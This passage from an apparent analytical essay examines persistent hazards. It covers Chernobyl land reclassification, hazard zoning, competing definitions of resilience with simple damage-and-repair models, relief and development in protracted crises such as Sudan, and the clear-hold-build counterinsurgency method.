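Smith, Levchuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *A protocol for the radiological assessment for agricultural use of land* that Ukraine has not reclassified any abandoned land since 1991, although contamination has declined. Thousands of people never left the "Zone of Obligatory Resettlement", which covers about 2,000 square kilometres outside the exclusion zone. They have schools and shops, but the law allows no official investment or use of land, according to the University of Portsmouth's *New research offers hope for safe agricultural revival in Chornobyl affected lands*.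 Smith and colleagues tested 100 hectares there and found that farm workers' doses would be well below the national limit. The researchers think Ukraine could reclaim up to 20,000 hectares.

### The common method

The four steps differ in detail from case to case:

1. **Measure the hazard, or something that indicates it.** Seismic activity can give months of warning on Montserrat. Nobody could time the next Canterbury aftershock, so engineers assessed how the ground would behave when it came.
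2. **Divide the land by expected harm.** The backlog formula, D/(r − d), has a single rate of new damage, d, but on Montserrat that rate was very different in Brades and in Plymouth. Zoning amounts to estimating d separately for each area, so that builders can work where it is close to zero.
3. **Set conditions for re-entry, and loosen them gradually.** Futaba let residents into some homes by day without a permit from November 2025, as The Japan Times (2025) reported, and Okuma began trial overnight stays in June 2026. Day visitors can leave quickly if readings worsen. It is much harder to move a town out a second time, so permanent return needs stronger evidence.
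4. **Relocate what nobody can protect at a reasonable cost.** This takes houses out of the backlog that builders might otherwise repair again and again.

People may be hurt if officials open a zone too early, but if it stays closed too long, residents settle elsewhere or, as in Ukraine's resettlement zone, live for decades in a place where nobody is allowed to invest.

### Disasters without an ending

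Kai Erikson, who studied the Logan County dam burst, argued that toxic disasters harm communities differently because they have no ending. Nobody can announce that the danger is over, so survivors cannot treat the event as past. Tierney and Oliver-Smith place Erikson among several scholars who expect worse and longer-lasting effects when the damage is hard to determine and when lawsuits and local conflict follow.

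Research published by Norris and colleagues in 2002 found that psychological outcomes depend less on whether a disaster is natural or technological than on how severe it is, how much each victim loses and how vulnerable people are beforehand.

Chernobyl offers evidence for both views. The evacuees of 1986 received an average dose of about 33 mSv, roughly what natural background radiation delivers in 14 years. Yet the Chernobyl Forum found an increase in psychological problems and a widespread tendency to blame radiation for any illness. That fits Erikson's view, because most people's fear was out of proportion to their measured exposure. But the evacuees had also lost their homes and lived through the economic collapse that followed the break-up of the Soviet Union. The Forum also attributes some of the distress to years of poor information from the authorities.

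Uncertainty about when a disaster will end could matter even if the distinction between natural and technological disasters explains little. Canterbury's earthquakes were natural, but for 15 months they had no clear end, a feature associated with technological disasters. In a survey five weeks after the February earthquake, 59% of Christchurch residents were worried about another natural disaster. If this uncertainty does matter, the New Zealand buyout may have helped by giving owners a date when their own part in the disaster would be over, while aftershocks continued.

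### Why zoning works here

Zoning works for these hazards because people can measure them and because drawing a boundary does not change them. In 2025 Ukraine's exclusion-zone agency made more than 15,000 field measurements and found no significant change in radiation, according to World Nuclear News' *Potential sites identified for SMRs in Chernobyl exclusion zone*. Detectors pick up caesium reliably, so a low reading in the right place is good evidence of a low dose.

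Contamination moves. In RBC-Ukraine's *Chornobyl catastrophe 40 years later*, an interview on the zone's risks, the expert estimates that rivers carry 90–98% of the radioactive material that leaves it. Dust, fires and vehicles carry the rest. Unlike a river or a volcano, an armed opponent could change route to avoid a monitoring station or wait until visitors have switched off their radios. Holding territory against an armed opponent therefore takes more than a map and a set of instruments.

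Chernobyl now also faces hazards from war, which radiation monitoring cannot predict. The military has mined some of the sites where scientists used to take samples, according to the University of Portsmouth's *The inconvenient truth about Chernobyl*. In February 2025 a Russian drone damaged the steel arch over the ruined reactor and started a small fire.

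## What is resilience when the damage keeps coming?

Zoning lets people rebuild where new damage is rare. It helps less with a power grid or port that a whole region depends on and nobody can move out of danger. If the damage continues, repairs may never fully restore service. Planners then need to know how much service they can maintain and how close it is to failing completely. Researchers discuss both questions using the term "resilience", which has three technical meanings.

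### Speed of return

In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, the ecologist Holling (1996) defines engineering resilience by how strongly a system resists being pushed from its normal state and how fast it returns. The definition assumes that the system has only one stable state, or that designers can keep it away from any others.

In 2003 the engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a way to measure resilience in communities hit by earthquakes. Q(t) is the quality of a service at time t, as a percentage of its normal level. The loss of resilience is the integral of 100 − Q(t) from impact to full recovery, which is the area between the normal and actual levels on a graph. If an earthquake cuts a city's water supply to 50% and crews restore it steadily over 10 months, the area is a triangle 50 points high and 10 months long. The loss is therefore ½ × 50 × 10 = 250 percent-months,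 the same as two and a half months with no water.

This measure lets a city compare stronger pipes, which reduce the drop, with extra repair crews, who shorten it. But it can give very different disasters the same score. A complete loss of water, repaired steadily over five months, also scores 250 percent-months, although people can live for months on half their usual water and only for days without any.

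With a persistent hazard, full recovery may never come, which leaves the integral with no upper limit. If the water supply levels off at 67%, the city loses another 33 percent-months every month. The total loss passes the earthquake's after seven and a half months and keeps growing. An analyst could avoid this by fixing a period, such as two years, or by reporting the loss per month. Both are sensible measures of how badly the service is doing, but they don't measure recovery.

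### How much disturbance a system can absorb

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, had earlier used resilience to mean the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. This is now known as ecological resilience. If the system is pictured as a ball in a bowl, engineering resilience is how quickly the ball rolls back to the bottom after a push, and ecological resilience is how hard a push it would take to send the ball over the rim and into another bowl.

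A system can have a great deal of resilience and little stability. The spruce budworm, an insect that attacks fir trees in eastern Canada, had six outbreaks between the early 1700s and when Holling was writing, and was very rare in between. Each outbreak destroyed much of the mature fir. That gave spruce and birch room to grow, and young fir then came up among them. The numbers of insects and trees fluctuated widely, yet the same mixture of species persisted for centuries.

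The trout of Lake Michigan showed the opposite pattern. Fishermen caught about six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940 and somewhat more over the next four years, but by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the Great Lakes by canal and was still scarce when the trout collapsed. Holling argues that heavy fishing had already used up the stock's capacity to absorb a shock, so something else would have destroyed it if the lamprey had not. An index like Q(t), based on the yearly catch, would have stayed high until just before the collapse.

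The textbook example of a system with two bowls is the shallow lake. Scheffer, Hosper and colleagues (1993), in *Alternative Equilibria in Shallow Lakes*, explain how such a lake could be stable either clear or murky. In a clear lake, plants grow on the bottom and keep the water clear by holding down the mud, taking up nutrients that algae need, and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. In a murky lake, plants get too little light to grow, so nothing holds down the mud or limits the algae. As fertiliser and sewage add nutrients, a clear lake may hardly change for years and then turn murky quickly. Returning the nutrients to their earlier level may not clear it, because the plants have gone. Scientists call this hysteresis, meaning that the system does not recover along the same path by which it changed.

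If that is right, a single well-chosen shock could restore a lake once its nutrient supply had fallen part of the way. Managers have tried removing fish that stir up the mud or eat the animals that feed on algae. Four well-studied lakes stayed clear for at least four or five years after this was done. Scheffer and colleagues also describe 14 flooded gravel pits at Great Linford in England. Those dug underwater started out murky with silt and stayed murky for decades, while those dug dry stayed clear. After some of the fish were removed from one murky pit, plants spread and the water cleared.

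Evidence from larger samples is less favourable to the idea that lakes have two stable states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. When they averaged several years of data, the lakes fell closer to a single line, with more algae where there were more nutrients. If lakes had two states, averaging should have separated them into a clear group and a murky one. Nutrients explained 46% of the variation in algae in single-year data and 84% in five-year averages. Some of that rise comes from the sample, since only 99 lakes had five years of records, and in those lakes nutrients already explained 71% of the variation in single-year data. But two stable states would not produce even the smaller rise from 71% to 84%.

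Graeber, a co-author, drew the practical conclusion in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that adding predatory fish cannot keep a lake clear in the long run, and that the only lasting remedy is to keep reducing the nutrients that flow in. *Dispelling doubts about an influential theory* (2024) argues the opposite, that alternative equilibria are common in shallow lakes.

If a system damaged by a persistent hazard has two stable states, a large enough intervention can restore it while some of the harm continues. If it has only one, its condition will worsen as the harm increases and improve as it eases, and the effect of an intervention will wear off. USGS's *Ecological resilience* (2016) suggests that a thriving city falling into a poverty trap is a human equivalent of a shift between stable states, but concedes that such shifts are difficult to predict. Ecologists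 have measured lakes for decades and still disagree about whether they shift this way, so a claim to know a city's tipping point needs very good evidence.

### Becoming a different system

Sometimes the old system is not worth returning to, or cannot survive. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) defines transformability as the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when conditions make the existing one untenable.

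Walker and colleagues give the example of the cattle country of south-eastern Zimbabwe. Decades of ranching had damaged the grazing land, and the terms of trade had worsened. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, the owners combined many separate ranches into a few wildlife conservancies, removed the cattle and fences, and managed the land together for tourism and hunting. A Q(t) based on beef would show a collapse with no recovery, while one based on income might show a good recovery. However, Walker and colleagues list Zimbabwe among the places where an autocratic regime later forced a transformed system back.

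Walker and colleagues kept transformability separate from resilience. Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) connected the two in *Resilience Thinking*, arguing that transformation at a small scale can make a larger system more resilient. Montserrat is a fairly good example. Plymouth stopped functioning as the capital, but the island kept a government because officials set up new offices in Brades.

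Almost any outcome short of extinction could count as a successful transformation. Walker and colleagues admit that the line between an altered system and a new one can be fuzzy. Transformative resilience is therefore a useful standard only if people state beforehand what they mean to keep, such as the population, their incomes or their right to vote.

### Pulses and presses

All three conceptions of resilience need to account for how the damage arrives. In 1984 the mathematician Edward Bender and the ecologists Ted Case and Michael Gilpin distinguished two kinds of experiment. In a pulse experiment, researchers change the numbers of a species once and watch the community return to its earlier state. In a press experiment, they keep the species at its new level until the other species settle at new levels. The same distinction applies to hazards, with an earthquake as an example of a pulse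 and mercury in a river or a siege as examples of a press.

A press, or sustained disturbance, can do harm that is hard to see, because a system can lose resilience while its state stays the same. Walker and colleagues describe how decades of fertiliser and manure have built up phosphorus in the soil around many lakes. A lake may still be clear while the range of conditions in which it can stay clear shrinks.

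Planners cannot predict the effect of a disturbance from its average strength. Holling (1996) compares two grazing patterns in the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa. Wild herds grazed the land intensely and then moved on. The heavy grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the intervals between grazing favoured more productive grasses that do not, so the land kept both. Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle at a steady, moderate density. The productive grasses then always had the advantage, the drought-resistant ones dwindled, and a drought could turn the land to woody shrubs.

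Holling generalises this into a rule that reducing the variability of a living system inevitably makes it less resilient. His evidence is the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive, which is about 40°C for cold-blooded land animals, 30°C for cold-blooded water animals, and 20°C for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly. Three groups of animals are weak evidence for "inevitably". A weaker version of the rule is plausible for cities. For example, a utility that has not had a power cut for 30 years may have stopped testing its generators.

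Many persistent hazards fall between a pulse and a press, because they strike repeatedly but leave time for some repair. Mathematicians represent these with "flow-kick" models, in which a system changes smoothly (the flow) until a sudden shock moves it (the kick). *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems* (2025) gives the example of a lake whose nutrients cycle continuously until a storm washes in more, and warns that purely continuous or discrete models can miss important behaviour.

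Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and Iams (2018), in *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow–kick dynamics*, found that the distance to a threshold overestimates resilience when shocks repeat. To illustrate with an invented example, suppose a city breaks down for good if its services fall below 50% of normal. The gap between current and normal services closes at a rate of 10% a month, and each attack lowers services by 30 percentage points.

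- **One attack** takes services from 100% to 70%, which looks safe.
- **An attack every 12 months** is survivable. After each one services are a little lower than the time before, but they never drop below 57%.
- **An attack every 5 months** is not. Services fall to 70%, then 52%, then 41%, so the third attack breaks the city.

Meyer and colleagues also found that spacing shocks further apart may not help if the shocks grow in proportion. In the same city, a 55-point attack every 22 months does the same average damage per month as a 30-point attack every 12 months, but the first 55-point attack alone cuts services to 45%.

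### A model of continuous damage and repair

Shocks that are small and frequent enough are simpler to treat as continuous. In *Bridging between continuous and discrete disturbances in ecological models*, Meyer raises the same choice for harvests and fires, which a modeller can treat as a steady drain or as separate events. The following illustrative model uses a steady drain and invented numbers, and does not describe any real city.

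Let Q be the share of a city's normal function that is working, from 0 to 1. Each month crews restore a fraction r of whatever is missing, and the hazard destroys a fraction h of whatever is working:

dQ/dt = r(1 − Q) − hQ

Here r is a rate, not a number of homes as in the earlier backlog formula. Q stops changing when repair equals damage, so r(1 − Q) = hQ, which gives Q = r/(r + h). With r = 0.10 and h = 0.05, function settles at 67%. Either doubling the repair rate or halving the damage rate raises it to 80%, because only the ratio of r to h matters.

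In the backlog formula, repair and damage were constant, so the builders either finished or never caught up. In this model, there is less to destroy and more to repair as function falls, so repair and damage always balance at some level of function above zero.

Speed of return is a misleading measure of resilience in this model. Without continuing damage, the city closes half of any gap in 6.9 months. With h = 0.05, it recovers half of an extra loss in 4.6 months, because its distance from the settling point shrinks at the rate r + h. A planner who measured only the speed of return would conclude that the damage had made the city more resilient, even though the city now returns to only 67% rather than 100%.

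The model also assumes that crews, parts and fuel come from somewhere safe. Often they come from the damaged city itself, whose repair crews need electricity, roads and food. In that case the repair rate should depend on how much is working:

dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q) − hQ

Function now settles at 1 − h/r and falls to zero if h reaches r. Epidemiologists use the same equation for an infection that persists in a population, where r/h is the basic reproduction number.

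| Repair rate r | Damage rate h | Function if repair comes from outside | Function if repair needs working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 53% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 0% |

The two versions, with and without outside crews, differ little when damage is light, but when it is heavy the city functions only with outside help. At a damage rate of 0.10, a city with outside crews keeps half its function, while one that depends on its own crews loses all of it.

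If repair needs working capacity, slower recovery does give a warning. The city recovers half of a small extra loss in about 14 months when h is 0.05, but takes almost six years when h is 0.09. Recovery after the hazard ends also depends on where repairs come from. Starting from 1% of normal function, a city with outside crews would get back to 50% in about 7 months, while one that had to rebuild its repair capacity first would need nearly four years.

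In both versions of the model, function declines smoothly as damage rises and begins to recover once damage falls, provided that something is still working. Neither version flips as the shallow lake is supposed to. A flip would require a minimum level of function below which repair cannot keep itself going. Holling describes such a threshold for animals that become too scarce to find mates. A power grid may have one too, if its power stations need electricity to start.

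For an adaptive hazard, the weakest assumption is that h stays constant. An enemy could let repairs proceed and then hit the repair depots, which would raise h and lower r at the same time.

### Enduring a danger that could be removed

Resilience has become a goal of public policy. Limn's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces its use in public health preparedness and infrastructure protection back to Holling's 1973 article. In *Brittle Power*, for example, Amory and L. Hunter Lovins credited Holling and called for a science of designing resilient systems.

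Critics object that resilience policy teaches people to endure dangers that someone should remove. A forest cannot get rid of the budworm, but a government can often close a factory that is poisoning a river. If it instead gives residents water filters and advice on coping, the people harmed have to adjust while the factory's owners carry on as before. If the residents cope well, officials may even take that as a reason not to act against the factory.

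The model of damage and repair supports part of this objection. Doubling r and halving h have the same effect on function, but crews have to keep up the extra repair every month, whereas closing a factory may be a single expense. Repair also has diminishing returns. With h at 0.05 and repair from outside, reaching 90% would take an r of 0.45, and no repair rate would reach 100% while any damage continued. Q is also an average, so 67% could mean that everybody in a city has two-thirds of their usual water, or that a third of the districts have none.

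One reply is that the theory never treated resilience as good in itself. Walker and colleagues state that "resilience is not always a good thing", and that managers sometimes have to overcome it. A murky lake can be resilient, and so can insect pests, which Holling found much harder to wipe out than lake fish because they vary so much from place to place and keep reinvading. Walker and colleagues also count removing the cause as a way of managing a system. For example, people can treat the phosphorus in a lake, or change how they farm so that less of it builds up in the soil. This is a good defence of the theory but a weaker one of policy, because a ministry can adopt the word "resilience" without trying to remove the cause of the damage.

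Removing a hazard can be impossible, take years, or backfire. Nobody can remove the Soufrière Hills volcano, and people in a besieged city need water before the siege is over. In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide to suppress the budworm. The trees survived, so the pulp industry built more mills, but the spraying had also partly protected the foliage that budworm eats across large areas of forest. According to Holling, this left both the forest and the economy open to a worse outbreak than any before.

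The objection is strongest where a hazard has an identifiable source that somebody could shut off, as at Minamata, and weakest where it has none. Hazards that people could remove only slowly or at great expense fall in between. A government that asks people to live with such a hazard should at least publish what removing it would cost and who decided against paying for it.

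## What becomes of relief and development when a crisis lasts for decades?

Aid agencies have long experience of helping people who live with an ongoing hazard, much of it from complex emergencies, which are humanitarian crises caused partly by conflict and the breakdown of authority. Aid workers traditionally separate relief, which keeps people alive for the next few months, from development, which raises incomes and improves services over years. This separation works well enough after an earthquake, but in a war that lasts 20 years, someone has to decide whether to keep trucking in water or lay pipes that a militia may blow up.

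### How long crises last

On 7 December 2026 the UN asked donors for $37 billion to help 148 million people in 41 countries during 2027, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). Most of what donors give will probably go to protracted crises. In 2025 these received 95% of the funding for UN-coordinated appeals, up from 54% in 2016, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026), a European Commission summary of a yearly review of aid spending. The same summary reports that the average protracted crisis has had a response plan for 15 years.

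Under a working definition from the research organisation Development Initiatives, a country is in protracted crisis once it has had UN-coordinated response plans for at least five years in a row. The number of countries meeting this definition rose from 13 in 2005 to 31 in 2019. The definition measures the aid effort rather than the harm, so a country could leave the list because the UN stopped writing plans for it, even if the crisis continued.

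The United Nations' *Protracted crises* (2018) put the average length of crises with an active appeal at only seven years in 2017, up from four in 2005. That average includes new crises, while the 15-year figure excludes those that have lasted less than five years. Crises are lasting longer, but comparing the two figures overstates the increase.

Displacement lasts about as long. *Global Trends* (2026), from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), counts 117.8 million people displaced by conflict and persecution at the end of 2025. About 70% of the refugees among them were in protracted situations, meaning at least five years in exile with no immediate prospect of a lasting solution. In Eastern and Southern Africa, the median time people spent as refugees or asylum-seekers between 2001 and 2025 was just under 16 years, and almost 19 years for families of five or more. These figures may be somewhat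 high, because UNHCR often learns that someone has left or died only when it next checks its records.

People also stop being counted as refugees without having recovered. In 2025, 1.9 million refugees returned to Afghanistan, most of them involuntarily, after Iran and Pakistan tightened their policies.

### The continuum

In the early 1990s many aid agencies adopted the idea of a continuum, a phase model tied to donors' budgets in which relief gives way to rehabilitation and then to development. *Linking Relief and Development* (Ross, Maxwell and Buchanan-Smith 1994) quotes the standard statement of the reasoning behind it, which Margaret Buchanan-Smith and Simon Maxwell, of the Institute of Development Studies in England, gave at a workshop that year. They argued that better development, such as irrigation, reduces the need for relief. Better relief contributes to development, for instance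 when agencies pay hungry people to build roads instead of handing out food. Better rehabilitation, with seeds, tools and mine clearance, eases any remaining transition.

Donors had a financial reason to like this, because relief had grown to more than 7% of official aid while total aid stagnated. In Britain, relief's share of aid had risen from under 2% to nearly 10% in a decade.

The best evidence for linking relief and development came from drought. Botswana's government had declared a drought in 20 of the previous 30 years, and in the 1980s relief took 14–18% of its spending. It ran public works in bad years and used existing clinics to feed children. Drought was a persistent hazard there, but it did not damage the clinics, and the country had a peaceful, fairly rich state throughout. But linking the two could cost more than plain relief. Maxwell estimated that paying people to work in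 Ethiopia would add at least 40% of the wage bill.

Ross and colleagues report that the workshop rejected the simple sequence from relief to development. A family that sells its oxen to survive one drought enters the next one poorer, so repeated shocks make it steadily poorer, and many poor households plan for "emergency as norm". The participants also called conflict the biggest fault-line in the subject, and most of their case studies concerned drought. The idea's leading proponents had therefore already conceded much of its critics' later arguments, but agencies still used the sequence in wars.

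### Sudan in the 1990s

Operation Lifeline Sudan began in 1989, at the end of a famine that had killed an estimated 250,000 people or more. The UN negotiated with the government and the southern rebels to reach civilians on both sides, and expected the operation to be short. Seven years later it was one of the largest relief operations in the world, and had cost about $264 million in 1993–95 alone. *Conflict, Conditionalities and the Continuum* (Macrae, 1996) summarises a review of the operation by a team that included Macrae.

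In government-held areas, aid agencies promoted the continuum. Donors were unwilling to give Sudan development aid, so in practice this meant less free food and more seeds and tools. But people who had fled the war had nowhere to plant the seeds. In south Darfur, many worked as sharecroppers, fell into debt and still did not have enough to eat. In Khartoum, the authorities had demolished the shelters of some 600,000 displaced people since 1991 and forced them to move. Donors, UN staff, charities and the government all defended the ration cuts, warning that free food would make people dependent. According to Macrae, each stood to gain if the situation appeared to be stabilising.

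*Conflict, the Continuum and Chronic Emergencies* (1997), which Macrae wrote with colleagues from the same review, sets three conditions for moving from relief to development, and finds that Sudan met none of them by mid-1997. The review suggests why:

| Condition | Sudan in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|
| Minimum security, respect for human rights, and access for aid workers | Officials demolished shelters and restricted relief flights |
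| Evidence from the field that the emergency is over | Many displaced people were worse fed than before |
| Donors accept the legitimacy of the government and of the rebel movements | Donors withheld development aid |

The second condition is a signal that the danger is over. If agencies had to wait for that signal before starting development work, people in a 15-year crisis would receive food parcels for all 15 years. The critics accepted prolonged food relief in Sudan because the alternative offered was fewer parcels.

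Sudan is strong evidence against cutting rations on the assumption that recovery must be under way. It is weaker evidence against doing development work during a war, because nobody funded much of it there. The critics could answer that donors had a good reason to withhold the money, since it would have gone through a government that was starving its own citizens.

### Who gains from a crisis?

In the relief-to-development continuum, war is an interruption, after which normal development resumes. Mark Duffield, a British scholar of aid and conflict, argued that many complex emergencies were long-lasting political and economic systems. People adapt to war by finding new ways to make a living and hold power. According to Ross and colleagues, Duffield observed that these ways are often predatory.

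David Keen's *The Benefits of Famine* (1994) showed how some groups gained from famine in south-western Sudan in the 1980s. Militias armed by the government raided Dinka villages and took their cattle. Merchants bought the remaining animals cheaply from hungry families and sold them grain at high prices. The government weakened people it regarded as rebel supporters. Some officials wanted the famine, so a planner who saw it as a failure of policy and offered them better policies would have misunderstood their aims.

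People can profit from a disaster without having caused it, as builders do after an earthquake. Keen's case is stronger because the same raids that made some people rich made others starve. It also matters whether those who profit can prolong the crisis. If they can, the hazard belongs with the enemy army in the classification at the start, even if no general directs it, because they will act to protect their income when somebody tries to end the crisis.

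The pattern also appears in the war that began in Sudan in 2023 between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, describes large quantities of gold leaving the country while weapons come in, according to Guyana Inquirer's *‘New world disorder’*.

### Why development aid needs a state

A relief worker can hand a sack of grain to a family and leave, but a water system needs somebody, usually the government, to grant the land, sign the contract, hire the staff and run the pumps once the engineers have gone. Where an armed group or a hostile government holds the area, the agency has to deal with it, and the people in charge gain from the deal. They can tax the contractors, give the jobs to supporters, take credit for the water and cite the agreement as a sign that foreigners recognise their rule.

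This is why the third condition for Sudan concerns legitimacy, which cannot be measured technically. Donors decide whom to recognise partly on foreign policy grounds. In Sudan, the UN official who coordinated relief in government areas also ran development programmes. Macrae points out that it is hard to rebuke the authorities for abuses while also working with them as partners.

Relief also strengthens the powerful, though to a lesser extent. Armed groups steal food or feed their fighters with it, and a state at war can decide who gets any. The Sudanese government controlled flights into rebel territory, and by mid-1996 its restrictions had cut deliveries in the south to 20% of the target for food and 30% for other goods. It also decided where the UN could assess needs.

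One proposal for avoiding predatory authorities was to work with local associations instead. *Rehabilitation in complex political emergencies* (1998) sets out the argument that aid agencies can begin to rebuild civil society during a war and so build political capacity from below. This argument has some merit. In Somalia, where the UN appeared to assume that no local institutions were left, some charities found groups to work with in hospitals. But a clinic committee still needs the permission of whoever has the guns, and may lose it if the committee becomes a rival.

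### Doing everything at once

If a crisis has no clear end, agencies could do relief and development at the same time and change the balance as conditions change. *The Relief-Reconstruction-Development Dynamic* works out this approach for Liberia between 1990 and 1997. Spiegel divided the country into areas and rated the level of conflict in each, so that agencies could rebuild in the calm areas while handing out food in the others. This resembles the zoning around a volcano, except that repairing a town in Liberia might give fighters a reason to capture it.

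The way donors paid for aid made such plans difficult. Chandran and Hajaj (2015), of the United Nations University, wrote that producing appeals "year after year for the same crisis looks ridiculous" when donors never fund them properly. The UN had introduced its first multi-year appeal in 2013. By March 2015 there were 13, covering 39% of the money it was requesting (Development Initiatives, 2015). One, for Syrian refugees, built on the national plans of the countries hosting them.

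The World Humanitarian Summit of May 2016 produced two broader commitments. Under the Grand Bargain, donors and agencies promised longer-term funding and more money for local organisations. UN agencies also agreed to plan relief and development together, over several years, towards shared results. In 2019 the main donor governments, through the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, adopted a recommendation that added peacebuilding, a combination aid officials call the humanitarian-development-peace nexus. Under the recommendation, donors should analyse a crisis jointly, coordinate their programmes and funding, and use development aid wherever possible and relief when necessary.

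Donors have mostly not done what they promised. In 2020, 22 of the UN's 25 humanitarian response plans were for crises at least five years old, yet Save the Children's *Focus on the Frontlines* found that the charity's own UN humanitarian grants lasted one year on average. Local organisations received 7.5% of humanitarian aid in 2024, directly or through intermediaries, according to ALNAP's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2025*, while the Grand Bargain's target was 25% by 2020. ALNAP, a network of aid organisations, also found that in 2023 relief overtook development aid as the main form of outside support for countries in long crises, excluding Ukraine, which is the opposite of what the reformers wanted. These findings cover only funding and don't show whether joint programmes help people where agencies do try them.

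The length of a grant can determine what gets built. Suppose that trucking water to a camp costs $1 million a year, while pipes cost $3 million to lay and $200,000 a year to run (these numbers are invented). Over 15 years, the trucks cost $15 million and the pipes $6 million. If fighters destroy the pipes with probability p each year, and engineers rebuild them every time, the expected cost of the pipes rises to 6 + 45p million dollars, which is still less than the cost of the trucks if p is below 20%. But a manager with a one-year grant would choose the trucks, because they cost $1 million in the first year and the pipes cost $3.2 million.

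A low p can also mislead. If a militia leaves the pipes intact but charges people for the water, the pipes look like a success even though they fund the militia.

### Is it still neutral?

Aid workers can cross front lines when each side believes they are not helping the other. Building up a ministry or promoting a particular peace settlement makes that harder to believe. The review of Operation Lifeline Sudan therefore recommended clearly separating relief from development.

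Separation does not make relief neutral, as the Sudanese government's control of flights showed. The UN did better in rebel-held areas, where it pressed the rebel movements to accept ground rules on the treatment of civilians. Macrae's review team endorsed this approach and wanted the same conditions applied in the north. These conditions covered how the parties treated civilians, unlike the economic and political conditions that donors attach to development loans.

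The case for separating relief from development seems strongest where the authorities are using hunger as a weapon, because anything that strengthens them may worsen the hazard. It is weaker where they are merely poor or disorganised. Most long crises probably include areas of both kinds, which is a reason to decide area by area, as Spiegel proposed, and to reconsider when control of an area changes.

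### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

People who argued over how to combine relief and development assumed there would be enough money for relief. Total humanitarian aid fell by 20% in 2025 to $33.3 billion, largely because of American cuts after the closure of the aid agency USAID, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Global humanitarian aid falls to decade low as donor funding shrinks*. UN-coordinated appeals received 35% of the money requested, the largest gap on record. UNHCR had raised $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it wanted for 2026 when it cut its request for 2027 to $7.1 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026).

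A smaller appeal can make a crisis look smaller. For 2026 the UN counted 239 million people in need, planned to help 135 million and gave priority to 87 million (OCHA, *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026*, 2025). It reached 95 million, and another 31 million with severe needs got nothing. The plan for 2027 covers 148 million of the 234 million in need (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027*, 2026). It is right to direct scarce money to the people in most danger. But Bradbury warned in *Normalising the Crisis in Africa* (2002) that agencies were coming to accept higher levels of distress as they took up developmental relief. A shortage of money can have the same effect if officials begin to treat the number of people they can afford to help as the number who need it.

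The cuts also make it less likely that water pipes will be built. An agency that cannot feed everyone this month will struggle to justify spending on water supplies for 2035, and Western governments have been reducing development aid as well.

Sudan's appeal was still among the largest in December 2026, 37 years after Operation Lifeline Sudan began, although the south is now a separate country. The International Rescue Committee puts the death toll of the current war at 150,000 and the number of people in need of aid at 33 million. Donors met 69.3% of the UN's appeal for Sudan in 2024, but only 35.4% of the 2025 appeal had been met when Alliance2015, a network of European aid organisations, reported on it. The UN is seeking $3.3 billion for 2027, which would be $100 for each person in need, or about 10 cents a day if donors again gave 35%.

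Many displaced Sudanese people have returned while the war continues. UNHCR counts about 3.6 million returns in 2025, some of them forced, while 952,700 other people fled abroad that year. Many returned to places with damaged infrastructure, few services and continuing insecurity. They need food now, but they also need wells, clinics and seed, whether or not the emergency has been declared over.

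## Can reconstruction work while insurgents are fighting it?

Fighters in a long war may damage a clinic by accident or tax a well to raise money. Insurgents can have a further reason to attack reconstruction, because they want to replace the government and a working clinic may increase support for it. The best-known method of rebuilding against such opposition is clear-hold-build, in which soldiers drive insurgents out of an area and keep them out, and civilians then rebuild it.

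### The three stages

David Galula, a French officer who had served in Algeria, described eight steps for defeating an insurgency in *Counterinsurgency Warfare* (1964). An army concentrates enough troops in one area to destroy or expel the main insurgent force, leaves garrisons in the villages, and makes contact with the residents while controlling their movements. It then breaks up the insurgents' political organisation, holds local elections, tests the winners by giving them real tasks, organises those who do well into a political movement, and finally deals with the last guerrillas.

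Robert Thompson, a British official who had worked in Malaya during its Communist insurgency, described four stages of counterinsurgency in *Defeating Communist Insurgency* (1966): clearing, holding, winning and won. He wanted governments to secure their most populated and developed areas first, even if insurgents kept some remote ones for a time. In Malaya, the British gave what was in effect a local all clear by lifting curfews and food controls in districts they called "white areas". They started in Malacca in 1953, seven years before the war officially ended.

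The US Army and Marine Corps set out the three-stage version in their counterinsurgency manual, *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* (2006):

| Stage | Main work | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Small units patrol, raid and search until organised resistance stops | Insurgent fighters are dead, captured or gone, and government forces are clearly stronger |
| Hold | Security forces, ideally local ones, live among residents and remove the insurgents' hidden organisation | Residents feel safe enough to cooperate openly |
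| Build | Civilian agencies restore services and local leaders take office | Local forces can protect the area, which frees troops for the next one |

Holding and building often overlap. Soldiers can pay residents to clear rubbish or dig wells while patrols continue.

Clearing removes the fighters but leaves behind recruiters and enforcers who look like everyone else. Finding them is mostly police work. Under the manual, the authorities take a census, issue identity cards and may impose curfews and travel passes. Insurgents may register too, to get genuine cards, so officials can require each applicant to bring two men from outside the family to vouch for them. The zones around a volcano need no such precaution, because the hazard is not hidden among the people applying for permits.

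Troops cannot guard everything, so they give priority to infrastructure that is both vital and likely to be attacked. In the manual's example, they leave a glass factory unguarded because insurgents have no interest in it, even though it matters to the local economy.

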